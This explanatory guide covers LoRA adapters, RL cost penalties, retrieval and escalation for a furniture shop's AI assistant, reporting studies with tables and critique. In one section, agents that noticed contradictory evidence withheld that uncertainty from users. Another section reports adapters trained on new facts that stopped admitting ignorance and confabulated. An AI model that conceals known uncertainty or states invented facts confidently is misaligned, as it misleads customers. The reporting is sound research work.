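RL can build costs into training. For example, the shop could set a reward of −50 for a wrong answer, −5 for a handover and −2 for each tool call. The assistant would then maximise its expected reward by following the cost rules above.

Much RL for tool use rewards only correct answers, so the model has no reason to avoid a needless call. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, report that models trained this way call tools even for elementary arithmetic. Their alternative, EAPO, samples 16 answers to each question and blocks tools in at least two of them, to test whether the model can manage alone. It then reduces the reward for a correct answer that used more calls than necessary. With d as the share of the 16 answers that are wrong, the reward is multiplied by

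d + (1 − d) · exp(−β(c − c_min))

where c is the number of calls in the answer, c_min is the fewest calls in any correct answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Take a correct answer with two more calls than necessary, and let β be 1. If 12 of the 16 answers are right, it keeps 35% of its reward. If only two are right, it keeps 89%. The penalty is therefore small on hard questions, where the model still needs to explore.

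On four sets of multi-step knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 51.6 with EAPO, compared with 46.8 with ordinary GRPO, and made 2.08 calls per question instead of 2.87. On mathematics, EAPO raised accuracy from 60.2% to 63.5%, but calls stayed at about one per problem. Many of those calls probably weren't worth making. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model got 90.2% right without tools, and the EAPO model got 92.0% right with about one call per problem. At the shop's prices, a gain of 1.8 points is worth €0.90, less than half the cost of a call.

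Removing the penalty raised calls on one set of knowledge questions from 1.99 to 3.49 and slightly lowered the score. Too large a penalty also reduced accuracy. Skipping the supervised training on 10,000 examples that preceded RL caused the biggest loss, cutting the score from 54.1 to 32.7. A shop would probably also need supervised training before RL for escalation. Chen and colleagues don't mention adapters in describing the training, so this result may not carry over to LoRA.

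Supervised training is cheaper, but it can teach the model only about situations included in its examples. With RL, the model can learn where a tool helps, but it has to try the tool many times in a realistic environment. Huang and colleagues describe a hybrid called CoBRA, which starts with supervised training and then compares the model's results on the same question with and without the tool. A shop could use the same comparison to measure the accuracy gain for its own cost calculation.

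### Procedures of 14 and 55 steps

A returns process involves many decisions in sequence. Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, argue that adapters of practical size can't learn such procedures well. They tested travel booking and Zoom support, with 14 steps each, and insurance claims, with 55. They drew each as a flowchart with branches and loops. Not counting repeated loops, the insurance chart has 2,381 possible routes, compared with 86 for travel.

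Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,912 training conversations for travel, 6,264 for Zoom and 2,700 for insurance, all following routes through the flowcharts. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on travel and Qwen3-8B on the other two, with either full fine-tuning or LoRA on all the linear layers. They didn't put the flowchart in the prompt, so the model had to learn the procedure from the conversations.

They then ran 200 test conversations per model with a simulated customer. Claude scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on whether the model had followed the procedure to a suitable end, and GPT-4.1 scored it separately.

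| Procedure | Trained weights | Task success (Claude) | Task success (GPT-4.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel, 14 steps | LoRA, rank 16 | 2.50 | 3.69 |
| | LoRA, rank 32 | 2.54 | 3.64 |
| | LoRA, rank 64 | 2.44 | 3.48 |
| | LoRA, rank 128 | 2.10 | 3.10 |
| | All weights | 4.11 | 4.32 |
| Zoom, 14 steps | LoRA, rank 32 | 3.99 | 4.34 |
| | LoRA, rank 128 | 4.14 | 4.43 |
| | All weights | 4.50 | 4.56 |
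| Insurance, 55 steps | LoRA, rank 32 | 1.90 | 3.15 |
| | LoRA, rank 128 | 2.10 | 3.33 |
| | All weights | 4.47 | 4.17 |

Full fine-tuning won every comparison under both judges, though the gaps were much smaller when GPT-4.1 was the judge. The travel adapters brought at least 95% of conversations to some kind of ending, but often skipped decisions or finished too early.

To explain the gap, Dennis and colleagues examined how full fine-tuning had changed each weight matrix. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-1 pieces ordered by size. The 128 largest pieces accounted for only 43% to 51% of the total change, measured by squared size, and no rank-128 adapter could reproduce more. They conclude that agents that must reliably follow procedures need full fine-tuning.

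### Whether low rank was the cause

The limit on reproducing the full update is mathematically sound, but it doesn't rule out a low-rank update that teaches the procedure. Many different weight updates can produce the same behaviour. Full fine-tuning isn't constrained to find a low-rank one, and much of the change it makes may not affect behaviour. Dennis and colleagues also didn't run this analysis on a task that LoRA learns well, such as a tone. If full fine-tuning makes equally high-rank changes there, the measurement can't explain why LoRA fails at procedures.

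Dennis and colleagues' results show that low rank didn't stop the adapter from learning to predict the training conversations. On held-out travel conversations, the rank-32 adapter reached a loss of 0.81, better than the 0.89 for full fine-tuning. They take this to mean that the adapter learnt surface patterns instead of the procedure. They may be right, but the gap could then come from how LoRA trains rather than from what a low-rank update can represent. Storage was almost certainly not the limit either. The rank-16 travel adapter had 13 million parameters, and at the 2 bits per parameter that Tan and colleagues measured, it could have stored a written description of 14 steps many times over.

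The choice of checkpoint may matter more. For full fine-tuning, the researchers kept the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss. For the travel adapters, they report 20 passes through the data and don't mention choosing a checkpoint. The rank-32 adapter's loss was lowest after three passes and then rose, so if they tested the adapters after all 20, they compared overfitted adapters with a full model taken at its best checkpoint. Overfitting could also explain why higher ranks did worse on travel.

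Dennis and colleagues used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for all the adapters, and argue that a different rate wouldn't have helped because the adapter had already converged. But the learning rate also affects which solution training reaches. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026), a rank-16 adapter did very poorly on one dataset at 10⁻⁴ and needed 2 × 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the rate they used.

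In other studies of adapters for tool use, scores didn't fall steadily as rank rose. *SCRIBE* (2025) got its best results on most measures at rank 256, the highest rank tested. *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that planning improved up to rank 32 and dipped slightly at 64.

The study also reports only the untrained model's loss, 2.22, and not a task score for how well it handles a booking, so the adapters' task score of 2.5 could be a large improvement or none at all. It would also have been useful to test the untrained model with the flowchart in its prompt, since procedures belong in the prompt under the design rule.

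The results are still a reason to doubt that an adapter trained on example chats will follow a long process from memory, but they are weak evidence that low rank makes this impossible. Dennis and colleagues limit the finding to adapters with the same rank on every matrix, one family of base models and customer-service procedures.

### One decision or many

Deciding whether to hand over a case now is a much smaller task than following a 55-step procedure. Kapoor and colleagues' rank-8 adapters could estimate whether a single answer was right, which is most of what the handover rule needs. Following the procedure also requires the model to remember which steps it has completed and which branch it is on. If an assistant makes each of ten decisions correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right in about 60% of cases.

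Real errors aren't independent, because a model continues from its own earlier mistakes. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that confidence can be calibrated at every step and still be wrong about the whole task. In tests on four models, with tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task. A developer should therefore check the handover threshold at several points in a long conversation.

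The Zoom procedure can end in escalation, but Dennis and colleagues score whole conversations and don't report whether the adapters escalated at the right time. Their results therefore aren't evidence against training an adapter to recognise when to escalate. The furniture shop could train one to do this, keep the steps of its returns process in a document, and have ordinary software enforce the €200 refund limit.

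### Escalation when the evidence conflicts

An assistant may also need to escalate because its sources disagree. *Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested how five agents handle this. The study trained no adapters, so it shows what existing agents do by default. In one setting, the agents received two passages with contradictory answers. In the other, they worked on long research tasks from three benchmarks, where the underlying model had started with a confident but wrong belief.

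The researchers measured whether an agent noticed the conflict, whether it took a further step to resolve it, and whether it told the user about any uncertainty that remained. They call the last of these escalation, although the agent doesn't hand the case to anyone. The escalation rate is

wrong answers that disclose a specific conflict ÷ all wrong answers

counted over the tasks with a conflict. A GPT-5 judge decides whether the final message qualifies. The message has to identify the disagreement or give specific alternatives, as in "one source gives 87 and another gives 95". A plain "I don't know" or "please verify" doesn't count, so the measure misses some honest replies that would be useful to a customer. It also ignores right answers, so an agent that reported a conflict every time would score 100%. The judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 72% of a sample that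 included many hard cases.

Agents often noticed a conflict without disclosing it. Claude Code, a coding agent run here with Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 90 out of 100 for recognising conflicts on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches. It got 52 of the 116 conflict questions wrong and never disclosed a conflict in those answers. With the two contradictory passages, the agent that used GPT-5 disclosed the conflict in 3.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 68% for one using Nvidia's much smaller Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B. Across all agents and benchmarks, more accurate agents tended to escalate less when they were wrong.

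The team then added an instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and disclose unresolved conflicts, but still give an answer. The table shows the effect for four of the agents on MoNaCo, whose questions require information from many documents.

| Model in the agent | Escalation rate, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.6% → 60.7% | 30.1% → 23.2% |
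| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.9% → 60.8% | 8.3% → 3.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.7% → 44.9% | 26.9% → 25.9% |
| Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B | 38.8% → 38.8% | 30.2% → 11.1% |

Three of the four became much more open about conflicts, and all four lost some accuracy. The researchers didn't test whether these changes were statistically significant. The instruction didn't always help: on GAIA, another benchmark, Claude Code's escalation rate fell from 50% to zero, but it had only 11 conflict questions there and at first got just two wrong.

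The furniture shop's prices give a rough idea of whether the instruction is worth the loss of accuracy. Suppose an undisclosed error costs €50, and any answer that discloses a conflict costs €5 because the customer then asks a person. Without the instruction, GPT-5's errors on MoNaCo would cost about €34 per question. With it, the total cost would be at most €19 per question, even if every correct answer also disclosed a conflict. The instruction would only raise costs for Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B, which made more errors with it and did not disclose a larger share of them.

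## Supplying facts by retrieval and training the adapter to use them

The furniture shop could train its returns policy into an adapter, which has enough capacity to hold it, but keeping the policy in a document is usually better. In tests with long texts, 8-billion-parameter models answered questions better with the text in the prompt than with an adapter trained on it. Storing facts in an adapter can also have side effects. In one experiment, training on just ten new facts eliminated a model's "I don't know" answers. An adapter can be more useful for handling documents, for instance by judging whether the retrieved pages answer a question, which it can learn to do without storing the facts in them.

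### How well an adapter recalls facts

Back and colleagues tested adapters as a store for facts on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Two of their tasks use isolated facts: a list of fictional names and phone numbers, and a list of false statements, such as "Paris is in Italy", that contradict what the base model learnt in pretraining. They trained adapters with ranks from 2 to 1,024 on lists of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. Adapters with higher ranks could hold longer lists, but doubling the rank didn't double the length. Adapters held the most tokens per trainable parameter at low ranks, around rank 4.

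Tan and colleagues' adapters, by contrast, stored more per parameter at higher ranks. Training time may explain the difference. Back and colleagues trained every adapter for 1,500 steps, far fewer than Tan and colleagues used on their smallest model, so training may have ended before the large adapters reached capacity.

Documents are harder for adapters to store than lists. For a third task, Back and colleagues used a language model to help write 450 questions about the introductions of 15 recent machine-learning papers. GPT-4.1 graded the answers from 0 to 10. Adapters trained on the original text averaged 3.2 on Llama and 4.6 on Qwen. Training instead on 40 question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4.1 generated from each introduction raised the averages to 5.9 and 5.4. Adding summaries, rewrites and the original text raised Llama's average to 6.8, just short of 7, the score for a mostly correct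 answer.

This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that questions and answers teach facts better than articles do. It also makes storing a manual's facts in an adapter more work, because a developer would first have to turn the manual into exam questions, and repeat at least part of this whenever the manual changed.

### One adapter, several adapters or the text itself

If one adapter is too small to hold all the facts, a developer can divide the facts among several. Back and colleagues split a 64,000-token phone list among eight rank-4 adapters and compared them with one rank-32 adapter with the same total number of parameters. The eight small adapters stayed accurate, but the single large one was overloaded.

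That test always used the adapter that held the number, but in practice software has to choose the adapter. Back and colleagues trained one adapter for each of the 15 papers and used an embedding search to pick the one that best matched the question. This worked less well than a single adapter trained on all 15 papers, because the search sometimes picked the adapter for the wrong paper.

They then tried merging the three best matches. The most reliable method, TIES, discards the smallest changes in each adapter. Where the adapters change a weight in opposite directions, it keeps only the changes in the direction with the larger total. This brought the score back to about the level of the single adapter. But merging in each extra adapter lowered the score, even when all of them were relevant. Text retrieval also has to find the right source, but it can put five passages in a prompt without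 blending them.

The most useful comparison for a developer is between adapters and the text itself. NarrativeQA contains questions about long stories, with answers scored by how much they overlap with a reference answer. QuALITY contains multiple-choice questions about long articles, scored by the percentage correct. Each of the separate adapters covered one chunk of a text.

| What the model had | NarrativeQA, Llama | NarrativeQA, Qwen | QuALITY, Llama | QuALITY, Qwen |
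|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 13.1 | 16.4 | 32.0 | 26.1 |
| One adapter | 27.1 | 25.8 | 42.4 | 44.1 |
| Three merged adapters | 22.4 | 21.2 | 42.4 | 46.3 |
| Retrieved passages | 29.2 | 31.2 | 63.8 | 64.5 |
| Retrieved passages and three merged adapters | 35.6 | 37.6 | 60.3 | 64.3 |
| Whole text | 33.8 | 35.2 | 70.2 | 72.9 |
| Whole text and one adapter | 35.4 | 32.3 | 64.1 | 67.5 |
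| Whole text and three merged adapters | 38.8 | 37.2 | 69.2 | 76.3 |

Adapters clearly store some information, because the model scored higher with one than with only the question in every case. But retrieved passages beat adapters in all four columns, by about 20 points on QuALITY, and giving the model the whole text worked better still. With Llama-3.2-1B, however, the adapter slightly outperformed retrieved passages on both tests. A model that small probably handles long passages too poorly to benefit much from them.

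Back and colleagues conclude that adapters work best alongside documents, and the NarrativeQA scores support this. The QuALITY scores are less encouraging. When the whole article was in the prompt, adding one adapter trained on that same article lowered accuracy by 5 to 6 points. The adapter held nothing that contradicted the article, so it must have made the model worse at using the text. (The table omits one adapter combined with retrieved passages. The published QuALITY scores for that combination are identical to those without any passages for all four models tested, which looks like a mistake.)

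### What a few new facts can cost

In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) measured what else changes when an adapter learns facts. They wrote 21,036 questions from DBpedia, a public database of facts, and put each one to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several different prompts. The model answered 2,732 correctly every time, 3,931 some of the time, and 14,373 never. The team then trained rank-1 adapters in the MLP layers on between 1 and 3,000 of the questions the model had never answered correctly, and asked all 21,036 again.

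The adapters learnt at least 98% of the new facts at every size. This was an easy test, because it reused the training questions. The side effects were large, including on the MMLU and TruthfulQA tests.

| New facts | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Questions the model declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 38.2% | 3,189 |
| 1 | 68.2% | 35.9% | 758 |
| 10 | 61.5% | 30.5% | 0 |
| 100 | 66.3% | 30.4% | 1 |
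| 3,000 | 57.9% | 29.4% | not reported |

Before training, the model replied to 15% of the questions with phrases such as "I couldn't find any information". Training on one fact removed three-quarters of these replies, and training on ten facts removed them all.

Training on ten facts lowered the MMLU score more than training on a hundred. The model had begun to give the same few answers to unrelated questions, and "Alençon", a French town, came up 9,393 times. It went from always answering 409 questions correctly to never doing so, while only 111 questions changed in the opposite direction. Limited capacity can't explain this, since even a rank-1 adapter can store far more than ten short answers. Pletenev and colleagues found that this problem was worst when the training set was small and consisted mostly of new facts.

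As remedies, they tried adding either paraphrases of each new question or questions that the model already answered correctly. The next table shows the results with 3,000 new facts.

| Added for each new fact | New facts learnt | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 57.9% | 29.4% |
| One known fact | 92% | 62.3% | 25.7% |
| Ten known facts | 48% | 55.4% | 26.3% |
| One paraphrase | 97% | 60.5% | 31.9% |
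| Ten paraphrases | 99% | 44.1% | 30.5% |

One paraphrase per fact slightly improved the scores on both exams, but ten per fact cut the MMLU score to 44%. Mixing in facts the model already knew did most to protect its existing knowledge of DBpedia. With 3,000 new facts, it was the only approach that improved more answers than it worsened. But with ten known facts for each new one, the model learnt only half of the new facts. Mixing in known facts didn't get the model to admit ignorance again either, probably because every added example also has a confident answer.

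These results probably overstate the damage from storing facts when it is done carefully. Pletenev and colleagues used a high learning rate and ten passes through the data, and they didn't test stopping earlier. Every training answer was only a few words long. The model may have stopped declining questions because no training example showed it declining, rather than because the facts were new. Examples of abstention, chosen as described earlier, might have prevented this. A few experiments on Mistral-7B also showed a drop in quality, so the damage isn't limited to Llama.

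### The case for turning documents into adapters

Some researchers want to store documents in adapters anyway, because an adapter adds nothing to the length of the prompt. Putting a document in the prompt makes the model process thousands of extra tokens, and a very long document may not fit at all. Retrieval shortens the prompt by selecting passages, but it can separate pieces of evidence that belong together.

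Back and colleagues describe several systems built on this idea. Parametric RAG trains an adapter for each document in advance, then finds and merges the relevant ones when a question arrives. Newer systems such as Doc-to-LoRA (2026) avoid a separate training run for each document by using a hypernetwork, a second network that reads a text and directly produces an adapter's weights. If hypernetworks become accurate enough, they would remove much of the work of updating an adapter.

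Back and colleagues found some evidence for the saving when they timed Llama-3.1-8B on 30 questions about one story. The model answered faster with an adapter because it had to process only the question. Even a system that merged three adapters for each question finished sooner than a model that processed the whole story 30 times. The timings include loading and merging the adapters, but not training them. Serving software can also avoid most of the repeated processing without an adapter, by storing a processed copy of the document and reusing it for later questions.

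Adapters also remain usable on very long texts. On 30 documents of 101,000 to 364,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B got 30% of answers right with an adapter and 20% with either retrieved passages or the whole text, a difference of only about three answers. On another set of texts longer than 100,000 tokens, retrieved passages did better, scoring 32.8 against 24.4 for an adapter.

The argument is strongest for a long manual that rarely changes and that many people ask about. It hardly applies to a returns policy, which might take up one page.

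### Changing, deleting and tracing a fact

Besides accuracy and speed, the shop has to consider how it will maintain its facts. Back and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test a system that keeps receiving updates, so the comparison on maintenance rests mostly on how the two methods work.

If the return period changes from 30 to 45 days, the shop only has to edit a document when the period is supplied by retrieval. If the adapter stored it, the shop would have to produce new training examples, train again and check for side effects like those Pletenev and colleagues found. It would also have to check that the old figure is gone, since a model may give the new answer to the trained question and the old one when the question is worded differently.

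Deleting a record from an adapter is harder still. A shop can remove a customer's record from a document store, provided it also clears any copies. But an adapter trained on many records has no separate entry to erase, so the safe option is to retrain it without that customer's data. Training one adapter per document solves this problem, because the shop can delete that document's adapter file.

Documents also make answers traceable, because the assistant can show the customer the paragraph it used and an employee can check it. With separate adapters, the shop knows at most which ones were active. Back and colleagues left out systems that learn on their own how to divide facts among adapters, partly because it is hard to tell which adapter in such a system holds a given fact.

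Finally, search software can check a user's permissions before it adds a page to the prompt, so a customer never gets the staff discount rules. If those rules are in the assistant's only adapter, any customer might get the assistant to reveal them. The shop could train separate adapters for staff and customers, but it would have to keep every restricted fact out of the customer adapter's training data.

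### Adapters that judge the evidence

An adapter can help a model work with documents without storing their contents. In *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Danilevsky, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) built five such adapters for Granite 3.2 8B, an open model from IBM. Each does one small job before or after the base model writes its answer. The table describes three of them.

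| Adapter | What it receives | What it produces | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | A conversation ending in a question or an answer, with or without documents | One of ten percentages, from 5% to 95% | 20 public datasets, with scores from a separate calibration method |
| Answerability | A conversation ending in a question, plus passages | "Answerable" or "unanswerable" | Human-written and synthetic conversations about government documents |
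| Citation | An answer and passages, both split into numbered sentences | For each sentence of the answer, the numbers of the passage sentences that support it | Synthetic conversations with generated citations |

The adapters may have memorised facts from their training data, but they output only a percentage, a one-word verdict or a list of sentence numbers, so they can't give a customer facts such as a return period or an order number. The base model still writes the answer, and its weights are unchanged.

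The certainty adapter is well calibrated. On MMLU, which wasn't in its training data, its average expected calibration error was 0.064, compared with 0.20 for the base model, and its highest error on any subject was 0.10, compared with 0.60. Its certainty scores apply only to Granite's own answers, for the reasons given earlier about labels from other models, and they don't measure whether a document supports an answer. If a customer asks about returns and the search finds nothing, the model might answer "14 days" based on EU law. The adapter could rate that answer as very likely correct, even though the shop's policy is 30 days.

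The answerability adapter addresses that case. On SQuADRun, which pairs single questions with passages, it had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 77, compared with 72 for Llama 2 7B. On the multi-turn conversations of MT-RAG, it scored 86, compared with 87 for Llama.

Danilevsky and colleagues also tested it in a complete system that retrieved five passages for each question. With the adapter, Granite declined 37% of the questions that the passages couldn't answer, up from 8% without it. But it also wrongly declined 12% of the answerable questions, up from 3%. The team combined these results in a score that gives 1 for correctly declining, 0 for a wrong decision, and a value for faithfulness to the passages when the model rightly answers. The adapter raised this score from 50 to 57.

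That is an improvement, but the system still answered 63% of the questions it should have declined. In the earlier MT-RAG test, the same adapter recognised 89% of unanswerable questions. Danilevsky and colleagues don't explain the difference. Real searches probably return many passages on the right subject that lack the needed detail, and these are harder to reject. A shop should therefore test such an adapter on the passages its own search returns.

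Better search reduces the number of questions to decline. Another of the five adapters rewrites a question so that it makes sense on its own, for example by turning "and for Microsoft?" into "Who is the CEO of Microsoft?" For questions that depend on earlier turns, this raised the share of all relevant passages that appeared in the top five results from 26% to 44%. Using the rewriting and answerability adapters together raised the combined score to 61.

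The citation adapter performed well against Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model. Llama wrote answers with citations, and the adapter then produced its own citations for the same answers. When citing whole passages, both scored about 60 on F1. The adapter's citations were more often correct, but it missed more of the citations it should have given. When citing exact sentences, the adapter scored higher on all four datasets, for instance 74 to 50 on one and 62 to 26 on another. The comparison somewhat favours the adapter, because it only had to cite, while Llama had to write and cite at the same time with one example to guide it.

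A fifth adapter rates how well the passages support each sentence of an answer. It scored 72 on F1 at detecting answers with unsupported content, compared with 46 for GPT-4 Turbo and 68 for a fine-tuned Llama-2-13B. These baselines are old, so the results are better evidence that small adapters can learn the tasks than that a developer needs them with a current model.

### An adapter that switches on partway through

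Calling several adapters in one conversation can be slow. For every token, each attention layer calculates a key and a value, two lists of numbers it uses to find relevant information and pass it to later tokens. The software caches these to avoid recalculating them. An ordinary adapter changes the matrices that produce the keys and values, so the adapted model can't reuse the base model's cache. To check one answer, it has to reread the whole conversation and every document in it.

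Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, solved this by applying the adapter only from a certain token onwards. If x_i is the model's internal representation of token i, W is the base matrix for keys and Δ is the adapter's correction, the key is

x_i W before activation, and x_i (W + Δ) after it.

The same rule applies to values and queries. Everything before the switch is therefore identical to what the base model calculated, so the adapter can use the existing cache.

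In the furniture shop, the base model would read the policy and the customer's question and write an answer. The software would then add a short marker that activates the citation adapter, which produces its sentence numbers and switches off. Suppose the conversation and documents are 10,000 tokens long and the marker is 20. An ordinary adapter needs work roughly proportional to 10,020², or 100 million. The activated adapter needs work proportional to 10,000 × 20, or 200,000. The actual reduction is smaller because other computation remains, but Greenewald and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to 35 times for the checking step. The whole process speeds up less because writing the answer takes as long as before.

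Greenewald and colleagues report that activated adapters achieve accuracy competitive with ordinary adapters, though they sometimes need a higher rank. They suggest that an ordinary adapter can prepare the information it will need by changing how the model represents the earlier text. An activated adapter has to use the base model's representation of that text.

This design also limits side effects, because an adapter that switches on only after the answer is complete can't affect that answer. Pletenev and colleagues' adapters were active for every question, so they could damage any answer. An adapter for house tone can't be isolated this way, because it has to be active while the model writes.

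### When the document and the weights disagree

Suppose the shop's adapter has learnt from old chats that customers have 30 days, but the policy in the prompt now gives them 45. When the model generates the number, attention to the document raises the probability of "45", while the adapter raises that of "30". Pletenev and colleagues review earlier research which found that models generally rely more on supplied text than on their weights, but that text on a closely related subject easily misleads them. Further training can strengthen or weaken this reliance on supplied text.

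Training can weaken the model's habit of using retrieved documents if the example answers don't match those documents. A developer might pair each old chat with the current policy, forgetting that some of the chats date from before the policy changed. If the change was from 30 to 45, training on those chats rewards the model for answering "30" when the number in the document is 45.

A simplified calculation shows the effect. Let s be the share of examples whose answer agrees with the document, and let c be the probability that the model gives the document's figure. If all the other answers give the same old figure, and nothing in the prompt shows which kind of example it is, the average training loss is

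−s · log c − (1 − s) · log(1 − c)

which is lowest when c = s. If 20% of the examples contradict the document, the best the model can do in training is to give the old figure a probability of 20%. An assistant that samples its words would then tell one customer in five the wrong period. Always choosing the most probable word would avoid this in the simplified case. In real chats, however, the model may find clues to the old answers, such as a product that the shop sold mainly before the change, and follow those instead.

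Training answers that the retrieved document doesn't support cause a related problem. A human agent may have given the return period from memory, while the retrieved page covers only delivery. The model can't copy the number from the page, so it has to memorise or guess it, as with the four-digit codes in Schwarzschild and colleagues' experiments. A model trained on many such examples also learns to answer without a source.

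The shop should therefore check every example answer against its document and correct or remove those that don't match. It can also vary the return period between examples, with 14 days in one policy and 45 in another, and make each answer match its policy. The model then has to read the document to do well, because memorising a single number won't work. Some examples should pair a page that lacks the answer with a reply saying the answer isn't there. To test whether the training worked, a developer can swap the document and see whether the answer changes with it.

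Measurements suggest that models often fail to follow their documents. Granite was instructed to answer from retrieved passages, yet it answered 92% of the questions that the passages couldn't answer. Better passages help, and when Danilevsky and colleagues added the query-rewriting adapter, an automatic score for how faithful Granite's answers were to the passages rose from 0.73 to 0.81. The closest evidence for a model tuned on facts is Back and colleagues' QuALITY result, in which an adapter trained on an article made the model worse at answering questions with that article in the prompt. Neither team gave a tuned model a document that contradicted its adapter, so their results don't show how often the shop's assistant would say "30".

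*LoRA Fine-Tuning Qwen3 4B for RAG*, an informal report by one engineer, shows how faulty examples can ruin this kind of training. The engineer wanted a small model to answer from research papers, cite them, write in plain prose and decline when the papers didn't help. Qwen3 4B itself generated 1,997 training examples, a fifth of them refusals. The engineer trained a rank-16 adapter on these examples and tested it on 15 questions.

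The answers contained 76% of the expected keywords without training but only 48% with the adapter, and their average length grew from 175 words to 1,614 because the model repeated its instructions before answering. According to the engineer, text from the system prompt had leaked into the training answers through the model's hidden reasoning, and the adapter learnt to include it in replies. The two versions of the model also ran at different numerical precision, which may have affected the comparison, and the report includes no score for correct refusals. Putting a few good examples in the prompt raised the keyword share to 78% without any training, but added about 350 tokens per question. The engineer later wrote a short check that rejects any training answer containing the opening sentences of the system prompt, which would have caught the fault before the 6.8 hours of training.

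## How behavioural training produces confabulation

A shop that keeps its policies in documents still has to train its adapter on example replies, and those replies state facts, some of which will be new to the base model. When supervised training teaches a model new facts, the model starts giving wrong answers to questions it used to get right, and a LoRA adapter prevents only a small part of this damage. The most reliable remedy is to control which facts the example replies contain.

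### New facts in ordinary examples

Unfamiliar facts are common even in general training data. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested how much Qwen3-4B, a small open model, could recall of the content in 3,468 crowd-sourced prompts and replies. They split each reply into single claims and excluded any that the prompt supplied or that needed no factual knowledge. Another model wrote five questions about each remaining claim, and the base model answered each question twice. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions drew a supporting answer and no more than two drew a contradicting one. About a fifth of the claims failed this test.

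The furniture shop's chats probably contain a higher share of details the base model doesn't know, because few public texts mention its depots, couriers or product names. Asking a large model to write the example chats doesn't solve the problem, because it will tend to add plausible details, such as a collection time or the name of a sofa, that the base model can't know.

### Errors that appear as new facts are learnt

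In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues put each question to a model many times, with different sample questions and answers in the prompt. They sorted the questions into four groups, ranging from facts the model always got right to unknown facts, which it never got right. Models fine-tuned on a higher share of unknown facts then made more errors about things they had known.

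Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, used the same sorting method to find the cause. Their questions covered four kinds of fact, such as which country a place is in. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not, and kept a separate set of known facts out of training, so any new error on that set must come from the training.

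In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learnt the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93%. Then it began to learn the unknown facts, and held-out accuracy fell to 78%. Without the unknown facts, held-out accuracy stayed level and ended at 96%, so fine-tuning alone didn't cause the errors. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B scored 11 to 12 points lower when trained with the unknown facts than when trained on known facts alone.

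Accuracy fell more on facts that the model knew less firmly. On held-out questions that the small model had answered correctly only some of the time, it fell from 64% to 43%. Training on known facts alone kept accuracy on these questions at about 60%, but on facts that the model could barely recall to begin with, accuracy dropped from around 15% to 4% or 5%. Training on the full mixture left accuracy on those facts at about 14%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on easy facts makes it harder for the model to recall facts it knows only weakly.

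### Three explanations and a test

Kaplan and colleagues consider three possible causes. The first is that every training example gives an answer, so the model learns to answer whether or not it has stored the relevant fact. The second is limited capacity, with new facts displacing old ones as the weights fill up. The third is interference, in which learning a fact about one thing disturbs what the model has stored about similar things.

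To separate these explanations, the team trained the model on invented places, each paired with a real country. Some names recombined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The questions and countries were the same for both. If a habit of answering or a lack of capacity caused the errors, both kinds of name should produce errors equally often.

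The model learnt all the new facts in every run, but its score on held-out facts fell by 39 points after it learnt a million facts about places with name-like names. When the places had identifiers instead, the score never fell by more than 4 points. The researchers also made intermediate names by replacing pieces of the name-like ones with pieces of identifiers. The score fell further when the new names were more similar to real cities, a similarity they measured inside the base model before any training.

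| Names in 10,000 new facts | Similarity to real cities | Points lost on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Changing the answers made little difference. With a million name-like places, the loss was 38 to 41 points whether the answers were real countries, invented countries or random identifiers.

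This is strong evidence against limited capacity, since a model that can memorise a million random identifiers with so little loss still has capacity left. It also explains how an adapter with plenty of spare capacity can still damage knowledge stored in the base model.

### How one fact disturbs another

Kaplan and colleagues describe recall as a kind of lookup. The model represents each subject, such as Milan, by a list of numbers k, and each possible answer, such as Italy, by another list u. One training step on a new subject j, with answer a, changes the score of answer y for an old subject h by

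η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

where η is the learning rate, ū is the average of the answer lists weighted by the model's current predictions, and the angle brackets measure how closely two lists point in the same direction. The middle term is how strongly the step favours answer y. The last term is the overlap between the two subjects, and if it is near zero, the old fact hardly changes.

Suppose that for Milan the model gives Italy a score of 5 and Greece a score of 3. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises Greece's score for Bergadena, and slightly for Milan too, because the two names have similar representations. If enough such facts raise Greece's score by more than 2 points relative to Italy's, the model will say Milan is in Greece. If Italy had led by only half a point, far fewer facts would have been enough. This fits the larger losses among facts the model knew less firmly.

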